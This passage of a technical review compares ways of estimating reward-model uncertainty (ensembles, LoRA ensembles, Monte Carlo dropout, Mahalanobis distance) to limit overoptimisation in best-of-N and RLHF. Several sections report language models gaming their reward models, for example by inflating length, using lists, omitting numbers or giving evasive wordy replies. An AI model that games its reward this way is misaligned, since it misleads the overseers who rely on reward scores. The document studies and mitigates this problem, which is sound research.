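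The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. If the two quantities are jointly Gaussian after a suitable rescaling, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two randomly chosen pairs of summaries, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error about 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Resampling the data made no significant difference. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, which shows that good calibration over many pairs is little evidence that disagreement can identify the pairs the ensemble gets wrong.

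Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model, but they did not test this. They also studied typical pairs of summaries, whereas the errors that hurt best-of-N occur among the highest-scoring of many candidates.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run used a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On Reddit summaries at the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

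The reward models disagreed more when one of them was used to select summaries. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave the same summaries an average of 2.63, and those from other runs gave them 2.35. So part of the first model's high score was specific to that model. The gap between its score and that of models with the same pretraining was less than half the gap with models from other runs, and less than a third at the two smaller model sizes. Two of the largest reward models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43 per cent of cases if they shared their pretraining and in 26 per cent if they didn't.

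This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation. Much of the error that looks shared within an ordinary ensemble, in terms of the algebra above, comes from the pretrained model rather than the preference data, so members with different pretraining can reveal it. Pretraining a language model five times was feasible at 3 billion parameters, but it costs so much for a current large model that few developers would do it just to get an uncertainty estimate.

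### What the penalty adds to the average

Any benefit of an ensemble could come from averaging, which improves the score, or from the penalty, which uses u. Eisenstein and colleagues report results for both in best-of-N, with five members per ensemble. The figures below are win rates, the percentage of prompts for which a larger T5 reward model scores the selected response higher than an ordinary sample from the original model. N is 64 for the summaries and 32 for Helpfulness, a set of conversations with an assistant.

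| Scoring method | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 3B | Helpfulness, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Same pretraining, mean | 70.0 | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Same pretraining, mean − standard deviation | 70.3 | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Different pretraining, mean − standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Different pretraining, lowest score | 72.7 | 88.3 | 79.2 |

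At 3 billion parameters, the plain mean was best in every comparison. Subtracting the standard deviation reduced performance by half a point on summaries and about two points on Helpfulness, which is half of what the ensemble had gained. The penalty helped only with the smallest reward models, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem. They fixed λ at 1, and a smaller penalty might have done better. But a developer who compared only a single reward model with a penalised ensemble could easily attribute to u an improvement that came from averaging.

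The larger T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the members, so it may make the same mistakes. As a check, the researchers used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the largest models' choices. It also rated the choices of single reward models significantly worse than those of ensembles on both tasks. Pretraining the members differently gave a significant advantage on summaries but not on Helpfulness.

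Coste and colleagues took best-of-N selection much further, to N = 12,500. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In half the experiments, they reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate the rate at which human labellers disagree.

With the 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three scoring rules ended about 30 per cent above the average gold score of a single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75 per cent, but the gold score eventually fell as N grew under the plain mean, though not under the worst-case or variance rules. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and 0.5 worked best.

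The difference between the rules was nevertheless small. At N = 12,500 with noisy labels, the mean beat single reward models on 57.8 per cent of prompts, and the variance rule beat them on 58.2 per cent. The gap was 1.5 points with the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and 3.6 points with the 7-million-parameter ones. Together, the two papers suggest that the penalty matters most when the members are small, the labels are noisy and N is in the thousands, and that averaging provides most of the benefit in other cases.

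The penalty had a clearer effect in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the language model towards higher-scoring responses. When they trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the members grew to about two and a half times its starting value, so the language model was drifting towards responses on which the members disagreed. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20 per cent. Each cautious rule still needed a small penalty on the KL divergence from the original model to prevent overoptimisation entirely. Without either rule, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, which lowered the final gold score.

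Noisy labels also raised the variance before any optimisation began. This is consistent with the variance being an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because noise makes a finite dataset less informative and so leaves more room for the members to differ. More comparisons would reduce their disagreement again. The disagreement doesn't measure how divided people are about a particular response.

### Errors that all members share

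Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for mistakes that ensembles fail to prevent. They took five reward models with different pretraining, trained language models by reinforcement learning against each one and against the mean of all five, and compared the outputs with the preference data. In the Helpfulness data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training, the share was roughly 50 per cent with three of the five reward models and with the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which lowers the risk of stating something false.

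Only some of these biases reflect a clear pattern in the labels. Labellers slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated the preference. But the figures for lists give no evidence that labellers favoured them, so the reward models must have come to favour lists in some other way, perhaps by extrapolating from features that lists share with good answers. Using different pretraining seeds did not prevent this, but all the runs used the same architecture, text sources and comparisons.

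Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that disagreement is informative near the decision boundary, where members separate good from bad responses at slightly different points. Far from the training data, all members may extrapolate in the same direction and give a strange response similarly high scores. Their example is a wordy reply that avoids the question but that every member rates above average.

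The experiments on lists and length used the mean score, and the researchers did not report how u changed as the outputs drifted, so the results do not show whether penalising u would have helped. Two of the five members did not push the share of lists to 50 per cent, so they may have disagreed with the others enough for a penalty to have some effect. It is harder to see how a penalty could have limited summary length, which grew substantially under the ensemble and its members.

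Of the three causes of a wrong score, a learned bias is the hardest to detect with an ensemble, because it usually appears in every member.

Coste and colleagues reported that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues found only mitigation. The labels may explain the difference. Coste's came from the gold model, with noise added by reversing some at random. Random reversals don't favour any kind of answer, so they don't teach all members the same bias, and if the gold model itself is biased towards long answers, then long answers count as good ones. Eisenstein's Helpfulness and summary labels came from people and could reflect those people's habits. Diversity can't explain the difference, because Coste's members all shared their pretraining, which was the weaker arrangement in Eisenstein's tests.

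Coste and colleagues illustrate what a gold model can miss with a prompt asking for the airport closest to Seattle. After PPO against a single reward model, the answer repeatedly calls the airport a major hub. The policies trained against the two cautious ensembles avoid this repetition and their answers read well, but one puts the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south of downtown. If none of the five reward models can check a distance, their scores won't diverge when it is wrong.

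The two papers also used different tests. Coste and colleagues checked whether the gold score fell. They mention that such overoptimisation was hard to observe without added noise, so the ensembles had little of it to eliminate in their clean-label experiments with best-of-N. Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific distortions, which can appear while the average score is still rising. When they considered the score alone, ensembles with different pretraining came close to Coste's result, and the larger judge's score fell only when the members had 220 million parameters. They add that they trained each language model roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues measured the score during training, when a model may not yet have learned to exploit all the weaknesses of its reward.

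All of these reward models are small by current standards, and the experiments are from 2022 and 2023. Larger reward models may make fewer mistakes, but size alone did not make ensembles more diverse. In Eisenstein's tests, the gap between ensembles with shared pretraining and those with different pretraining persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

### Cheaper ensembles

Storing and running K complete reward models takes a lot of memory and compute, so several researchers have let the members share most of their weights. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows. The added weights are often less than 1 per cent of the original model, and each member of a LoRA ensemble needs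 only its own A and B.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that a plain ensemble of this kind gave poor uncertainty estimates. They suspected that the members were too similar, since each one learns only a small update to the same weights, so they train the members to differ. They stack the A matrices of all members into one matrix, which has as many independent rows as a single A if the members are identical and K times as many if they are completely different. The number of independent rows is hard to optimise, so they maximise a smooth substitute, the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), divided by the overall size of the matrix. For five members with rows of equal length at right angles to each other, this ratio is √5, or about 2.2, times what it would be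 if all five were identical.

The method makes the adapters different, but they can still produce the same scores, even where the reward model is wrong. In addition, the training loss of Zhai and colleagues uses only the ensemble's mean score, so one member can contradict the labels as long as the others compensate. Some of the disagreement between members may therefore be an artefact of joint training, whereas in an ordinary ensemble each member is a plausible interpretation of the data on its own, and disagreement reflects what the data leave open.

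Zhai and colleagues use the standard deviation as u and penalise it during reinforcement learning on summaries and assistant conversations. They report that the penalty was key to reducing overoptimisation. They evaluated the uncertainty estimates by measuring how well the predicted preference probabilities matched actual accuracy. Gleave and Irving had found good calibration of this kind in ensembles whose disagreement barely correlated with error, so this test doesn't establish that a high u indicates a wrong score.

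In a multi-head model, the members share one backbone, which computes a feature vector z for each response, and differ only in their output layers. The extra heads add very little computation, since the backbone runs once and each head is a single weighted sum of the features. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on another reward-model design, cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

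When reward heads share a backbone, two responses with the same feature vector get the same score from any given head, so disagreement between heads can't separate them. If the backbone represents a padded answer the same way as a thorough one, every head will score the two the same. The heads may also disagree very little. With a fixed backbone, the Bradley-Terry loss has no separate local minima as a function of the head's weights. Heads trained to the minimum on the same comparisons therefore end up the same, except in directions of feature space that the comparisons never cover, where they keep their random starting weights. To preserve more disagreement, developers have to resample the data, stop training early or let the heads' training update the backbone.

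Another way to reduce compute is to average the members' weights into a single reward model, as WARM does. This may make the score more robust, but a single model produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to use as the uncertainty estimate u.

### Dividing by the variance

Instead of subtracting disagreement from the mean score, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses it to make the KL penalty heavier for responses with a high variance. This limits how much training raises the probability of an uncertain response, whatever its score. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/(βσ²)), so the change depends on the score divided by its variance.

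They fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 80 times with this variance-aware method and 80 times with ordinary PPO, using ten reward models of 2 billion parameters and a larger reward model as the judge. Ordinary PPO made the model worse than the original in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 5 per cent for the variance-aware method. The average quality of the two groups did not differ significantly.

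r/σ² would be a poor rule for best-of-N, though, because it depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. With the standard deviations in the first table, it gives A 22, D 12 and C 1.5, so it would select A, the candidate with the lowest score. A revised version of the 2024 paper solves the problem by first subtracting an average of the scores for that prompt, weighted towards the more certain ones. For the four candidates this average is 2.40, and the rule selects D, with results of 2.8 for D, 1.2 for B, 0.4 for C and −4.5 for A.

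The revised paper also compares this rule with the mean-minus-variance penalty. In one test, a language model wrote 16 candidates for each of 512 prompts, and 20 reward models of 1 billion parameters each scored them. The researchers then shifted probability slightly towards the higher-scoring candidates and measured how often this gave a lower gold score than choosing at random. This happened in 29 per cent of cases with the mean score, 31 per cent with the variance penalty and 24 per cent with the centred ratio. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model, the variance penalty again performed almost the same as the plain mean, while the ratio reduced the risk at least fourfold.

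These tests are more recent than Coste's and use larger models, and their results are unfavourable to the usual penalty. A few details weaken this evidence, however. Banerjee and colleagues set λ to 0.1, whereas Coste and colleagues found 0.5 best for best-of-N. They also estimated a separate variance for each response and ignored correlations between responses. Offsets create such correlations, and they made up most of the raw variance in Banerjee and colleagues' own measurements on RewardBench. Unless the scores are centred first, the offsets would obscure the differences in reliability that any penalty depends on.

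The tests also concern small changes to a whole distribution, and every candidate affects those changes. Subtraction and division lower the priority of a response with a high score and a high variance in much the same way. If the score is low and the variance is high, subtraction pushes the response down further, while division moves it back towards the average. This difference matters in training, where low-scoring responses also influence the weights, but best-of-N would hardly ever return such a response under either rule.

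## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout gets several scores for each response from one reward model and uses their spread as u, so a developer doesn't have to train an ensemble.

### From training to inference

Dropout began as a training technique to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability p and divides the remaining activations by 1 − p, so that the next layer receives the same input on average. A mask records which units are off. Since any unit may be missing, the network learns not to depend on any particular combination of units. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, so the same response always gets the same score.

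Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on at inference time. The reward model scores the response K times, each time with a new dropout mask. The mean of the K scores is the reward estimate, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty estimate. This resembles an ensemble of K members, except that the members are thinned copies of one network and share most of their weights.

Averaging the reward over dropout masks offers little protection against exploitation on its own. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that the average over all masks is another fixed reward, which a generator can exploit like the original. The paper uses this to explain why image generators still collapsed onto a few high-scoring outputs when earlier researchers applied dropout to the reward function at rates above 95 per cent. But the penalised reward r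 − λu is also a fixed function once K is large, so the argument doesn't favour it over the mean.

### The Bayesian reading

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) gave a theoretical reason to treat the spread as uncertainty. Bayesian inference uses the training data to update a prior distribution over the network's weights to a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. Each set of weights produces a prediction, and the spread of these predictions over the posterior is the epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network, so variational inference looks within a simpler family of distributions for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior.

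Gal and Ghahramani build their family of approximate posteriors from dropout. They set random columns of a weight matrix to zero, which has the same effect as switching off the units that feed those columns. Only the matrix entries are adjustable. Minimising the KL divergence then means minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the training loss averaged over masks, which a single random mask per example estimates without bias. The second keeps the distribution close to the prior and is approximately a penalty on the squared weights, which is the weight decay that many developers use anyway. On this reading, ordinary dropout training already performs approximate Bayesian inference, and each pass with a new mask draws one sample from the approximate posterior.

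The derivation assumes that dropout acts before every weight layer and was on during training, and that the weight decay matches the prior and the size of the dataset. The exact model underlying it is a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. The derivation also yields a constant for observation noise, which Gal and Ghahramani add to the variance of the K predictions. This constant is the same for every input, so it would not change which response best-of-N selects under a variance penalty.

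*Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) disputes the derivation. The dropout distribution puts all its probability on matrices of a special form, and the true posterior gives such matrices a total probability of zero. The KL divergence between the two is then undefined, so training can't be minimising it. This removes much of the justification for the method, though the spread of the predictions could still be useful.

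### The spread at a linear output layer

In the simplest case, dropout acts only on the feature vector z, just before a linear output layer with weights w. The score in one pass is

r = Σ w_j z_j m_j / (1 − p),

where m_j is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Each m_j has variance p(1 − p), and dividing m_j by 1 − p divides its variance by (1 − p)². The masks on different features are independent, so their variances add up:

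variance = p/(1 − p) × Σ w_j² z_j².

With p = 0.1, w = (1, 1) and z = (2, 2), the average score is 4, the variance is 8/9 and the standard deviation is 0.94. Listing the masks gives the same result. Dropout keeps both features in 81 per cent of passes, for a score of 4.44. It keeps only one in 18 per cent, for a score of 2.22, and neither in 1 per cent, for a score of 0.

Each product w_j z_j is one feature's contribution to the score, and u depends only on these contributions and p.

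| Contributions | Score | u at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 1.89 |
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Sixteen of 0.25 each | 4 | 0.33 |
| 10 and −6 | 4 | 3.89 |

Doubling the activations doubles both the score and u. The penalty can then put the first response ahead of the second only if λ exceeds 4.2. Among responses with equal scores, u is larger if the score comes from a few large contributions or from large ones that cancel. A large u could therefore reveal that a reward model relies too heavily on one feature, such as length. However, the penalty would also lower the score of an answer that does well because of a single feature for correctness, and u would not reveal a length bias spread over hundreds of units.

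The formula has no term for how much training data lay near z. A tax answer with z = (2, 2) gets a u of 0.94 whether the reward model learned from three comparisons about tax or three million, unless the extra data change the weights. The spread can be smallest where training data are scarcest. If the training responses never differed in some feature, the comparisons provide no evidence about its weight, and weight decay pulls that weight towards zero. A large value of this feature in a new response then adds almost nothing to u, although the feature's effect on quality is unknown.

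Many current language models also normalise their last hidden layer, so z has about the same length for every response, apart from a learned scaling of each feature. If the output weights, with this scaling included, all had the same size, u would be about the same for every candidate. Differences in u therefore come from whether a response's large activations coincide with large weights.

The same dependence on activations may partly explain an early success. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa and extended the curve beyond the data. Far from the data, an ordinary network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted an absurd value, but with a wide band of uncertainty. The dropout network used ReLU units, whose activations can grow without limit as the input moves away from the data.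 For a network with tanh units, whose activations stay between −1 and 1, they plotted the band at four times as many standard deviations to make it visible.

### More data and the dropout rate

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout distribution does not narrow as data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a short proof for the case where every training example is duplicated. Training minimises an average loss, which duplication leaves unchanged, so the trained weights and the spread over dropout masks stay the same. A Bayesian posterior would narrow, because it counts each copy as another observation.

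Dropout's uncertainty estimate can fail to shrink even when the additional data are new. Osband and colleagues' result, which they call "somewhat contrived", concerns a duplicated dataset, and duplication should not make a reward model more confident. But suppose that one response has a feature that the other lacks, and that 75 per cent of labellers prefer the response with the feature. A reward model with a single weight, trained with p = 0.1, settles on a weight of 0.99 and a dropout standard deviation of 0.33, whether it is trained on 40 comparisons or 4,000. Over the same range, the usual large-sample approximation to the Bayesian standard deviation falls from 0.37 to 0.037.

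Label noise can move the dropout spread in the wrong direction, making u lower where people disagree more. For example, if only 60 per cent of labellers prefer the response with the feature, the weight drops to 0.36 and the dropout spread to 0.12, while the Bayesian figure for 40 comparisons barely changes, at 0.32.

One reply is to tune the dropout rate. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) attributes Osband's problem to the fixed rate and the fixed width of the distributions that dropout mixes, because neither can adapt to the data. In the example with 4,000 comparisons, a rate of about 0.001 would give the right spread. Concrete dropout, a later variant, learns the rate during training. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation in the limit, but note that there is no guarantee of how quickly the estimate converges or how far it is from exact Bayesian inference.

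A better dropout rate p may not help best-of-N. If dropout is applied only at the output layer of a trained model, changing p multiplies every candidate's u by the same factor, which has the same effect as changing λ. Changing p therefore can't raise u for tax answers while lowering it for ordinary chat. A separate rate for each feature could change the order of the candidates, but those rates would still be the same for every response.

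*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout compressed its estimates of epistemic uncertainty into a narrow range, and suggested these estimates might be good enough when only relative values matter. In best-of-N, a larger λ can undo a uniform compression, but it also magnifies any noise in u.

Osband and colleagues prefer an ensemble in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. Training makes the members' predictions agree where there are data, while the fixed networks make them differ elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this method reproduces the Bayesian posterior exactly.

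### Dropout inside the network

Dropout in earlier layers changes the feature vector itself. If the masks have only a small effect, the variance of the score is roughly

p/(1 − p) × Σ (a_j × ∂r/∂a_j)²,

where a_j is the activation of unit j and ∂r/∂a_j is how fast the final score changes with it. At the output layer this derivative is the weight w_j, which is the same for every response. Deeper in the network it varies from one response to the next, so u can reflect more than the size of the activations.

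The best argument for Monte Carlo dropout is that training pushes the thinned networks to agree on the training comparisons but not on unfamiliar responses, so their scores may diverge on the latter. With the Bradley-Terry loss, small random changes in the score difference between two responses add about ½s(1 − s) times the variance of that difference to the loss, where s is the predicted probability that the labelled winner is better. The push to agree is therefore strongest on close comparisons, where s is near ½. The same argument applies to ensembles, but the thinned networks share their weights, and a learned preference for long answers is likely to survive in all of them.

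Early evidence on unfamiliar inputs was mixed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), a study of collision avoidance, notes that dropout had been overconfident on novel observations. The researchers combined it with an ensemble, running each member under several masks that switched off 30 per cent of the units. They report that the combination reliably detected novel situations, though this doesn't show how much dropout contributed.

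Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discretizing Reward Models* that reward models usually train without dropout. They acknowledge that the method then isn't an exact estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but say they find it useful in practice. Without dropout, training doesn't directly push the thinned networks to agree on any input, so u measures how stable the score is when parts of the network are dropped, and a wrong score can be stable too.

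The masks can also distort the score. Viswanathan and colleagues applied 2 per cent dropout to four public reward models and averaged the scores from four passes. On prompts with several equally good answers, they measured how often every correct answer outscored every wrong one. Averaging changed this share by at most 2 percentage points for three of the models, but lowered it from 83.3 to 71.6 per cent for the fourth, GRM. A developer can avoid this by ranking on the ordinary score and using the masked passes only for u, though a large distortion also casts doubt on u. Alternatively, they can fine-tune the model with dropout on, or restrict dropout to a linear output layer, where the average over masks equals the ordinary score.

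### Shared masks and sampling error

The candidates for a prompt can share K masks, or each can have its own. Suppose two features contribute 2 and 2 to one response's score and 2 and 1 to another's. With separate masks at p = 0.1, the second response outscores the first in 16 per cent of passes. This never happens with shared masks, because each mask removes the same features from both responses. The standard deviation of the difference between the scores is 1.20 with separate masks and 0.33 with shared ones.

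Sharing dropout masks across responses doesn't change the expected u of either response. But it makes each pass act like one ensemble member scoring all the candidates. A developer can then centre the scores as in an ensemble, which removes variation from features that encode the prompt. Common software draws a new mask for every response and token, so the developer has to program the sharing.

u is unreliable when K is small. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the standard deviation from K passes has a relative error of about 1/√(2(K − 1)), which is 41 per cent for 4 passes, 24 per cent for 10 and 16 per cent for 20. The absolute error is proportional to u, so it is largest for the responses with the most uncertain scores.

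These errors matter more as N grows. In the earlier example with four candidates, C had a score of 3.4 and a u of 1.5, and D had a penalised score of 2.6 at λ = 1. C overtakes D if C's estimated u falls below 0.8. With 10 passes, and assuming everything else is exact, this happens about 2 per cent of the time. If the sample contains 100 candidates like C, each with its own masks, the chance that at least one overtakes D is 88 per cent. With only 4 passes, a single candidate like C has a 16 per cent chance of overtaking D. Shared masks reduce the problem because the errors of similar responses then tend to rise and fall together.

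The Gaussian assumption fails when a score depends heavily on one unit. At a dropout rate of 2 per cent, there is a 92 per cent chance that this unit stays on in all four passes. The score then looks stable even though dropping that unit would change it drastically. For dropout at a linear output layer, the variance formula gives the exact u from the weights and the feature vector, without sampling.

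### Uses on reward models

Researchers have mostly used dropout to decide which comparisons people should label. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tests dropout and ensembles as ways to choose the next pairs of trajectories (recorded sequences of an agent's actions) to label. The reward network learns from preferences between trajectories. The paper applies dropout to the network's last layer, and repeated passes give a distribution over each trajectory's total reward.

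Mehta and colleagues brought the idea to language models in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023). They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how far training has changed the probability of a response:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

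where π is the fine-tuned model, π_ref is the model before fine-tuning and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The last term has no effect on best-of-N. Mehta and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted the uncertainty of the model that makes the decisions, not of a proxy for it.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls this construction MCD-DPO. A dropout layer sits just before the language-modelling head, the layer that turns features into token probabilities. During training, both responses in a comparison share a dropout mask, which fits the Bayesian reading because one draw of the weights should account for the whole comparison. At inference, 20 masks give each response 20 implicit rewards, whose standard deviation is u. The researchers tried dropout rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on six base models with up to 4 billion parameters, and their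 selection procedure never chose 0.01.

The output-layer formula above does not apply directly to MCD-DPO, because its reward is a sum of log-probabilities over all tokens. This sum makes u sensitive to response length. If the tokens vary by similar amounts, a response four times as long has about twice the u when the mask effects on different tokens are independent, and up to four times the u when they are positively correlated. Penalizing u would therefore partly penalize length. This might reduce a bias towards long answers, but it would not identify which long answers receive too high a reward.

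Viswanathan and colleagues apply dropout to ordinary scalar reward models to group responses with similar rewards, rather than to penalise responses whose rewards are uncertain. They argue that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that reinforcement learning exploits these differences. Their method runs four dropout passes per response, treats each reward as an independent Gaussian, and calculates the probability that two rewards lie within a chosen distance Δ of each other. It groups responses if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group, then replaces their scores with the group's rank.

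In this method, a larger u makes two responses *less* likely to share a group. If two rewards have the same mean and the standard deviation of their difference is 1, they almost certainly lie within Δ = 10 points of each other. If that standard deviation is 10, the probability falls to 68 per cent, below the 80 per cent that the researchers required for two of their reward models with this Δ. When u is small compared with Δ, the grouping depends almost entirely on the ordinary scores.

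Training on the grouped rewards gave better results than training on the raw ones in 10 of 24 comparisons and was not clearly worse in any of the others. The researchers didn't compare their method with grouping by a fixed gap without dropout, so the gain may have come from the grouping alone. They also found that using 3, 4, 8 or 12 passes made no difference, but grouping hardly improved on the raw scores in that test, so the result is only weak evidence that the accuracy of u matters little.

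These results concern a benchmark and reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, grouping would leave the responses in the top group tied, so the developer would need another rule to choose between them. There appears to be no published test of best-of-N that subtracts a dropout-based u from the score of a scalar reward model, though a limited search could have missed one. Yu and colleagues test the penalized score r − λu in best-of-N, but they estimate u by a different method.

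## Mahalanobis distance in feature space

Mahalanobis distance needs only one reward model and one forward pass per response. It measures how far the response's feature vector z is from the feature vectors of a reference set of examples treated as typical. This distance is the uncertainty estimate u, and it does not depend on the reward score.

### Fitting and measuring

A developer runs every reference example through the reward model, stores its feature vector, and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show which features tend to rise and fall together. The distance of a new response is

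D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25, so that Σ = diag(4, 0.25). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are D = √(2²/4) = 1 and D = √(2²/0.25) = 4. The second point has the larger D because reference examples often differ from the mean by 2 in the first feature but almost never in the second.

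Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between features. Suppose one feature tracks an answer's length and another tracks its informativeness, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A long, informative answer at (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1. A long, uninformative answer at (2, −2) has a distance of 6.3, although neither value is extreme by itself. This is the best case for the method, because a reward model may overrate padded answers like the second one. However, a short, informative answer at (−2, 2) also has a distance of 6.3.

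### Estimating the covariance

A feature vector with 4,096 entries, a common size for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, has a covariance matrix with 8.4 million distinct entries. With 4,096 reference examples or fewer, Σ has no inverse, because the examples don't vary in some directions. *Igeood* (2022), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, notes that this often happens and that the pseudo-inverse then replaces the inverse. The pseudo-inverse leaves out the directions without variation. If every reference answer is in English and some direction is active only for Japanese text, a Japanese answer's activity in that direction adds nothing to D.

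Shrinkage is a better remedy: it replaces Σ with (1 − α)Σ + αvI, where v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix and α is a small fraction. Every direction then has some variance, and a departure in a direction that was constant in the reference set counts heavily. In the example with diag(4, 0.25), setting α = 0.1 reduces the distance of (0, 2) from 4 to 3.0 and barely changes the distance of (2, 0).

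The inverse of the covariance matrix can exist and still be a poor estimate. Suppose a developer fits 128 Gaussian features to 256 examples. The average squared distance of those examples is about 128, but new examples from the same distribution average 260 because the fit reflects chance variation in its sample. With 12,800 examples, the average for new ones falls to 129. Inflation that affects all candidates equally need not harm best-of-N selection. But sampling errors also change the relative weight of different directions, and the heaviest weights go to directions whose variance the sample underestimates.

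### Layers, pooling and the chi-squared threshold

A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so the developer has to choose which ones make up z. Many reward models compute the score from the final layer's vector at the last token, so that vector is the natural choice. Averaging over all tokens is an alternative, but it makes the distance depend on the answer's length. If token vectors varied independently, the average over a 20-token answer would typically lie five times as far from the mean as the average over a 500-token answer, so short answers would look unusual just because they are short.

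Earlier layers can be better than the final layer for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Lee et al. (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, found that this was often true in image classifiers, and they combined the distances from several layers with learned weights. In a reward model, earlier layers probably encode more information about wording and subject and less about what determines the score.

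To turn a distance into a yes-or-no decision, developers often assume that the reference vectors are Gaussian. D² then follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features, which gives the probability that a typical example would lie at least as far out. For two features, this probability is e^(−D²/2), or 61 per cent for (2, 0) and 0.03 per cent for (0, 2). For 128 features, a typical D is about 11.3, and 1 per cent of reference responses should exceed 13.0. With the poorly fitted covariance above, estimated from 256 examples with 128 features, a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary responses would flag about 99 per cent.

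The method assumes that features are Gaussian, but real features may not be. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced its uneven results on image classifiers to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, which severely violate this assumption. Scaling every vector to the same length consistently improved detection across 44 models. The gain may be smaller for reward models built on language models that already normalise their last hidden layer. Best-of-N uses D as a continuous penalty, so it doesn't need a threshold, but a poor fit can still rank the candidates wrongly.

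### From image classes to generated text

The method became popular through Lee and colleagues' work on image classifiers, which can be highly confident about images unlike any in their training data. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object has ten clusters of feature vectors, and under a single Gaussian fitted to all of them, the empty space between clusters would count as typical. Lee and colleagues therefore computed a mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix for the spread within classes, then measured the distance from an input's feature vector to the nearest class mean. Sharing the matrix helps when examples are scarce, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) points out.

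In one test, a classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar images showed house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, using the classifier's own confidence rejected 32 per cent of the house numbers, using the plain Mahalanobis distance rejected 55 per cent, and an earlier method called ODIN rejected 87 per cent. Combining several layers alone raised the Mahalanobis result to 91 per cent, and shifting each image slightly towards its nearest class before measuring the distance alone raised it to 92 per cent. Using both raised it to 96 per cent. The shift has no direct equivalent for text, because text can't change by tiny amounts.

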